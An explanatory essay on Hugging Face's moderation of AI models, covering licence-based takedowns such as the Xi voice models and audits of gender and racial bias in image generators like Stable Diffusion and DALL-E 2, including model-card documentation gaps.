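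It was also hard to tell who had asked for the removals. Hugging Face publishes the takedown requests it receives, but it had blacked out part of the 22 August 2023 request about the singing model and published none for the Winnie-the-Pooh Space. After 404 Media reported on a draft of Gorwa and Veale's study that November, the company restored some of the text and said that the request came from the rights holder. The index in Hugging Face's *takedown-notices* lists 15 notices between June 2022 and July 2024, and names so-vits-svc as the requester in all three Xi cases. Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether the requester had acted under official pressure.

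404 Media found models on the Hub that did essentially the same thing with the voice of Joe Biden, then the US president. The impersonation rule cannot explain the difference unless Biden had given his consent. An innocent explanation is that Hugging Face acted on complaints and had received none about Biden. But enforcing licences this way lets software developers choose which politicians people may mock with their software.

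In 2021, the Beijing Network Industry Association sent GitHub similar requests to remove programs that synthesised Xi's speech, which it said broke Chinese law by harming "national honor and interest". GitHub apparently refused to remove them worldwide, since Gorwa and Veale could still access many of them from Europe. GitHub also publishes the full text of such requests, citing concern about censorship in its *Government Takedown Policy*, where it says the notices document "their potential to chill speech".

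GitHub's demand came from the Chinese side under Chinese law, while Hugging Face says its own came from a software author. The licence is such an effective ground for removal because a breach is not limited to one country, whereas a host can comply with Chinese law in China and leave a model up everywhere else. The Xi model therefore disappeared even for people in countries where satire of a head of state is legal.

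The same could happen with many other licences. Hugging Face's Content Policy allows it to restrict anything that violates "an applicable License", and Gorwa and Veale found no closed list of the licences it would enforce. The licence of Baichuan 2, a Chinese language model, requires users to obey the laws of the People's Republic. Meta's Llama 2 licence ends if a user trains another model with Llama or brings a copyright claim against Meta over it. If staff enforced all such terms, they would be applying Chinese speech law and protecting Meta's business through the procedure they use against harassment. If they enforced only the clauses that match the company's own rules, they would hardly need to cite the licence.

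### Objections and a partial answer

Gorwa and Veale doubt that even well-intentioned licences are a good basis for moderation. A typical copyright complaint concerns whether someone may distribute a file, and the host can often settle it by checking who owns the work. An OpenRAIL complaint may depend on what people do with a model outside the Hub, or on the meaning of a word such as "realistic". Staff would have to decide, for instance, whether an image model's nude pictures of a real woman are realistic enough to break the rule. Vague terms can help her argue for removal, but they can equally help a company or government that wants a satirical model removed.

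They also point out that nobody has to enforce a licence. A developer can forbid abuse and then ignore it, which leaves enforcement to the host. In that case, they write, licences are just "more expensive, less consistent, and more narrowly applicable forms of content moderation". A licence also restricts the people who receive a model, but not what the model generates. GPT-4chan would have written the same posts even if Yannic Kilcher had released it under a licence that forbade harassment.

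The complaint about vagueness is weaker than the other two, because the Content Policy is also vague and staff have to interpret it anyway. A licence has one advantage over the policy, which is that it still applies after a model leaves the Hub, but this matters little if later users never see the terms and no one pursues those who break them.

Giada Pistilli, Hugging Face's ethicist, told Analytics India Magazine that OpenRAIL was part of a broader framework and would not succeed in isolation. *Stronger Together* (2023), which Pistilli co-wrote, argues for combining licences with ethical charters and technical documentation. A charter sets out the values behind a project, which could help a moderator interpret a vague clause. Documentation tells users what the model can do and where it fails, and the licence adds legal force.

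This combination answers the objection about vagueness better than the one about enforcement, because a charter doesn't oblige anyone to act on a breach. It also has to reach the people who use derived models, and documentation tends to get shorter as models are derived from others. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent model's card is, on average, about twice as long as its child's.

In July 2023, Hugging Face also put a restrictive custom licence on its own software, text-generation-inference, a program for running language models. It wanted to stop larger companies from offering exact copies of its paid cloud services. Julien Chaumond, one of its founders, said in 2024 that the experiment "wasn't successful", in a statement quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. The licence brought in no extra business by itself, and the legal uncertainty of non-standard terms complicated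 outside contributions. Because its purpose was commercial, its failure isn't evidence about whether OpenRAIL prevents harm. But volunteers who want to build on someone else's model face the same uncertainty with any unfamiliar licence, and McDuff and colleagues' online tool alone produced more than 300 customised licences in 14 months.

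## The bias issue: image generators and model documentation

Gates and licences target people who might misuse a model, but an image generator can also do harm when its user means well, for example by drawing nearly every chief executive as a white man. *Ethics and Society Newsletter #4*, published on 26 June 2023, covers this kind of bias in text-to-image models, which produce a picture from a written description, or prompt. In it, Hugging Face argues that bias "cannot be meaningfully addressed with technology alone", because it is bound up with the society in which people build and use a model.

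The issue repeats a previous newsletter's point that developers can tackle bias at every step, from deciding who takes part and defining the task to choosing the data and training the model. It also lists five places where bias can enter an image generator.

### Where the bias comes from

The most obvious source of bias is the training data. Image generators learn from captioned pictures collected from the web, and if the captions are mainly in English, the model will probably learn Western ideas of what things look like. For example, the issue shows pictures of "a house in Beijing" from the Chinese model ERNIE-ViLG beside pictures from Stable Diffusion.

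Developers can make the bias worse by filtering this data. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* compares a model trained on unfiltered data with one trained on data from which the company had removed sexual and violent images. Given the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, while the filtered model drew almost only men. OpenAI suspected that its data showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the filter might also be biased. Either would cause the filter to remove more images of women than of men. Some of those images would be harmless, because OpenAI had set the filter to remove too much rather than too little.

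A count of captions supported this explanation. Filtering made the word "woman" 14% rarer and "man" only 6% rarer. If a dataset started with 1,000 captions containing each word, 860 with "woman" and 940 with "man" would remain, so women's share would fall from 50% to about 48%. This change is too small to explain the near-disappearance of female chief executives. Presumably the filter removed a much larger share of some kinds of picture than others, or training exaggerated the difference.

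OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving more weight in training to the kinds of image the filter had removed most often. In its simplified example, a filter removes 75% of dog photos but only 50% of cat photos, and counting each remaining dog photo twice restores the balance. With the new weights, the changes for "woman" and "man" shrank to about 1%. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*, OpenAI also made the filters less strict for the next version, which reduced the bias against images of women.

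This technical fix worked well because OpenAI had a clear target, the unfiltered data. It did nothing about the bias already in that data, and OpenAI called fixing that bias a "difficult sociotechnical task". So the newsletter's claim holds for choosing a target, but engineers can do a lot once someone has chosen one.

Bias can also come from the component that interprets the prompt. Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2 relied on CLIP, a model that links text to images and tends to treat white, middle-aged men as the default person. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) compares neutral prompts with versions that specify a woman or a man, and traces the gender bias to the text embedding, the numbers that represent the prompt before image generation begins. The same pattern appeared in all three versions of Stable Diffusion tested, although they did not all use the same text component.

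The fourth source is the latent space, the model's internal representation of images. Researchers can steer a model through this space. The issue shows pictures of firefighters that a method called Fair Diffusion made more varied in this way. These pictures are better evidence of a possible fix than of a separate source of bias.

Finally, safety filters check finished pictures. Stable Diffusion's filter caught mostly sexual content and missed violent or gory images. These gaps make it a poor filter, but they don't show that it treats groups of people unequally.

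### The Stable Bias audit

Much of the issue's own evidence comes from *Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023), a study by three Hugging Face researchers and a colleague in Leipzig. The study compared Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and DALL-E 2. Its first version, from March 2023, used 3,150 prompts that named one of 150 professions, either alone or with one of 20 adjectives, such as "Photo portrait of an ambitious plumber". Another 68 prompts named a gender and an ethnicity. Each system generated ten images per prompt, for a total of 96,540 across the three systems.

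A generated face belongs to nobody, so there is no real gender or ethnicity to look up, and the researchers did not want software to guess one from appearance. They compared pictures with each other instead:

1. They took the 2,040 portraits from the 68 identity prompts, such as "Photo portrait of a Black woman at work".
2. An image-analysis model turned each portrait into a list of numbers, so that similar portraits had similar numbers, and the researchers sorted these into clusters (24 in the final version).
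3. They placed each profession picture in the cluster it most resembled.

A picture of a laboratory technician might therefore fall into a cluster built mostly from prompts for Black women, without anyone labelling the technician as a Black woman.

In the March version, more than 97% of DALL-E 2's pictures of chief executives fell into a cluster associated mostly with white men, although women held 29.1% of these jobs in the United States. The final version grouped 146 professions by women's share of the US workforce. The table gives the percentage of pictures that fell into clusters associated with the word "woman".

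| Professions, by share of women | US workers | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 7.5 | 8.5 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| Second fifth | 26.5 | 15.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| Middle fifth | 47.1 | 32.2 | 23.1 | 6.0 |
| Fourth fifth | 68.4 | 54.3 | 46.3 | 21.6 |
| Highest fifth | 86.8 | 83.0 | 78.3 | 56.3 |

DALL-E 2 also did worst on race. In the professions with the most Black workers (22.1% of the workforce on average), 4.5% of its pictures fell into clusters associated with Black people, compared with 16.8% for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

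Because the method avoids identity labels, a cluster's share is not a count of women. Some clusters mix prompts for women and non-binary people, and some pictures of women may be in other clusters. As a second measure, Luccioni and colleagues used software to caption the pictures. Among captions that mentioned a gender, 38% described a woman for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 33% for Stable Diffusion 2 and 20% for DALL-E 2. The captioning software has its own biases, but both methods put the three systems in the same order, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact percentages.

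### Image generators in 2026

These three systems are now old, and newer ones are not reliably better. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated 8,000 pictures of 20 occupations with four generations of Stable Diffusion. The share of men was 77.0% for version 1.5, 77.3% for 2.1, 81.0% for SDXL and 70.1% for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Women make up 48% of US scientists but 1% to 18% of the scientists in these models' pictures.

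Current commercial systems also have strong defaults, though not always the same ones. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, gave four neutral prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. Software classified 96.4% of the 3,200 people as white. Gemini drew women 93.7% of the time and GPT drew men 70.6% of the time, but the wording of the prompt could reverse GPT's default. "A human being" produced 99.2% men, while "someone" produced 72.5% women. Both this audit and Gupta and Brown's used software to assign genders, which the Stable Bias researchers had tried to avoid. Misclassified faces could shift the figures somewhat, but hardly enough to remove gaps this large.

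Developers seem to have made more progress on gender bias in pictures of groups than in pictures of individuals. Entezami, Lan and Endres (2026) took 25 prompts from university course material for *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education*. When OpenAI's GPT Image 2 drew one person, it drew a man in 125 of 134 cases. Its pictures of people programming together showed 114 men and 105 women. An audit that used only group scenes would have found little gender bias in the model.

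Counting who appears in generated images misses some biases. Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, studied 51,300 faces from 27 generators, made with prompts that never mentioned looks. On both of their main automated measures of attractiveness, every generator's white faces scored higher on average than its Black faces. The gap was much smaller when the researchers applied the same scoring software to photographs of real people, which suggests that bias in the software does not fully explain it. In a hiring experiment with 570 people, participants who had seen generated faces chosen for their attractiveness rated real candidates as less hireable and less trustworthy.

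The fourth issue criticised the lack of a standard benchmark for bias in image generators. Several benchmarks now exist, but none is standard. In *BAFIS*, Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026) published a dataset and a platform for collecting human judgements, and found that the usual bias measures only partly agreed with users' ratings. *BiasIG* (2026) covers eight models and reports fairly balanced results on sex for all but Stable Diffusion 1.5, but much worse results on race. SDXL is among the models with fairly balanced results on sex, yet it drew 81% men in Gupta and Brown's test. Because results can differ this much between tests, a developer could choose the benchmark that makes its model look least biased.

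### What the audits needed from openness

Luccioni and colleagues designed their method to work on closed systems. It needs only prompts and pictures, so they could test DALL-E 2 through OpenAI's API. But they could not tell whether OpenAI was altering their prompts before the model received them, or whether they were using the same model from one day to the next. Altered prompts were a real possibility, because OpenAI had announced in July 2022 that it had added a technique to make the pictures more diverse. The DALL-E 2 results therefore describe OpenAI's service on certain dates and not necessarily the underlying model.

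With downloadable weights, researchers can fix these conditions and repeat a test years later, as Gupta and Brown did with Stable Diffusion 1.5. They can also look inside the model, and they could trace gender bias to the text embedding only because Stable Diffusion was open. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) examines whether generation settings, a possible source of bias that the newsletter did not list, change the gender bias in Stable Diffusion's pictures of lawyers. Luccioni and colleagues also tested 11 popular models from the Hub, all built on Stable Diffusion, and found that the diversity of their pictures varied with how people had fine-tuned the models.

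Openness makes bias easier to study, but it does not make a model less biased. The closed system did worst in 2023, but *EmergencyBias* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse when it tested seven newer models on scenes such as floods and car accidents. The two open-weight models were the most skewed by gender, age and skin tone combined. In scenes generated by one of them, FLUX.1-dev, the more common gender made up about 95% of the people scored, compared with about 59% for Google's Gemini model. Two open models are too few to support a general rule. Still, Tang and colleagues could try a repair on both by adjusting how the models represent the prompt.

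### Whose values a corrected model should have

One response to bias is to build models that show society "as we wish it to be". The newsletter asks whose wishes these would be, since values differ between cultures and change over time, but does not answer.

Anyone who measures bias has to answer at least part of this question. Gupta and Brown use two standards, an even split between men and women and the US workforce. Women make up 87% of US nurses, so a model that drew 87 women in every 100 nurses would have no bias by the workforce standard and a large bias by the even-split standard. If its developer changed the number to 50, the results would be reversed. The first version of Stable Bias also states an ideal, that pictures should be diverse and the mix of people should not change with the profession. By that standard, images that matched the workforce would be biased. The US workforce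 is also an odd standard for a user in Lagos or Seoul.

*Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) proposes making the demographic target explicit. A language model looks up demographic proportions for a prompt, cites its sources and gives a confidence level, and the system then writes varied prompts to match those proportions. If it finds no good statistics, the default target is an equal share of each skin type. People can then see and dispute the target, which is better than a hidden default, but someone still has to decide whether the statistics or the equal shares are the right goal.

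The newsletter also argues that the harm depends on how people use a model. A graphic designer has many chances to notice a stereotype and change the prompt. A tool that helps forensic artists draw suspects is much more dangerous, because it can reinforce racial bias in police work.

The police example is the stronger half of this contrast. If a witness remembers only a man of about thirty in a dark coat, the generator must invent his skin tone, hair and jaw. Even if thousands of its sketches were perfectly balanced across demographic groups, those details could still be wrong in the one sketch that officers circulate. The remedy in this case is to keep the tool out of the procedure, which is a decision for the police or lawmakers, not engineers.

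The newsletter understates the risk of bias when designers use image generators. A designer who needs one picture of a programmer and gets a man has no reason to object, because the skew is visible only across many pictures. Those pictures then reach people who never saw the prompt, and the hiring experiment suggests that generated faces can affect how people judge real candidates.

### Model cards and training data

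The newsletter recommends publishing the results of bias tests and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model fail) alongside the model's weights. The model card is the natural place for these results, and Hugging Face's ethics page lists well-documented models among its examples of "rigorous" work.

Few uploaders do this. *Responsible AI in the OSS* (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, 2025) examined 456,545 usable projects on the Hub as of June 2024. About 15.9% had documentation of how the model performed in evaluations, and 2.2%, or roughly 10,000 projects, had any documentation of risks. The study left out gated models and included many projects with hardly any users, so the percentages may be higher for the models people actually download.

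Popularity and skill do not guarantee good documentation, however. Among 7,902 better-described open-source projects, those that reported evaluations were much more likely to document risks. But among 789 models on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked language models by their test scores, higher-scoring models were less likely to document them. Hugging Face could have required a risk section for entry to the leaderboard. Its earlier internal study had found that people considered this the longest and hardest section of a model card to complete.

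Fine-tuning can change who appears in the pictures, as seen in the 11 Stable Diffusion models, so copying the original developer's model card is not enough to document a derived model's bias. Each derived model needs its own bias test, but the hobbyists who make many of these models are the least likely to run one.

Disclosure of training data has also declined. Longpre and colleagues had annotators check the most downloaded models on the Hub and found that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data roughly halved between 2022 and 2025. The steepest drop came in 2023, when the share fell to 58.5%. Part of the decline reflects a change in what people download, since the text-analysis models that dominated the Hub before 2022 usually had disclosed training data. The figures cover all kinds of model, so the trend for image generators alone may differ. Without the data,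 outsiders can still measure a model's bias, but they cannot repeat OpenAI's caption count to find out whether a filter caused it.
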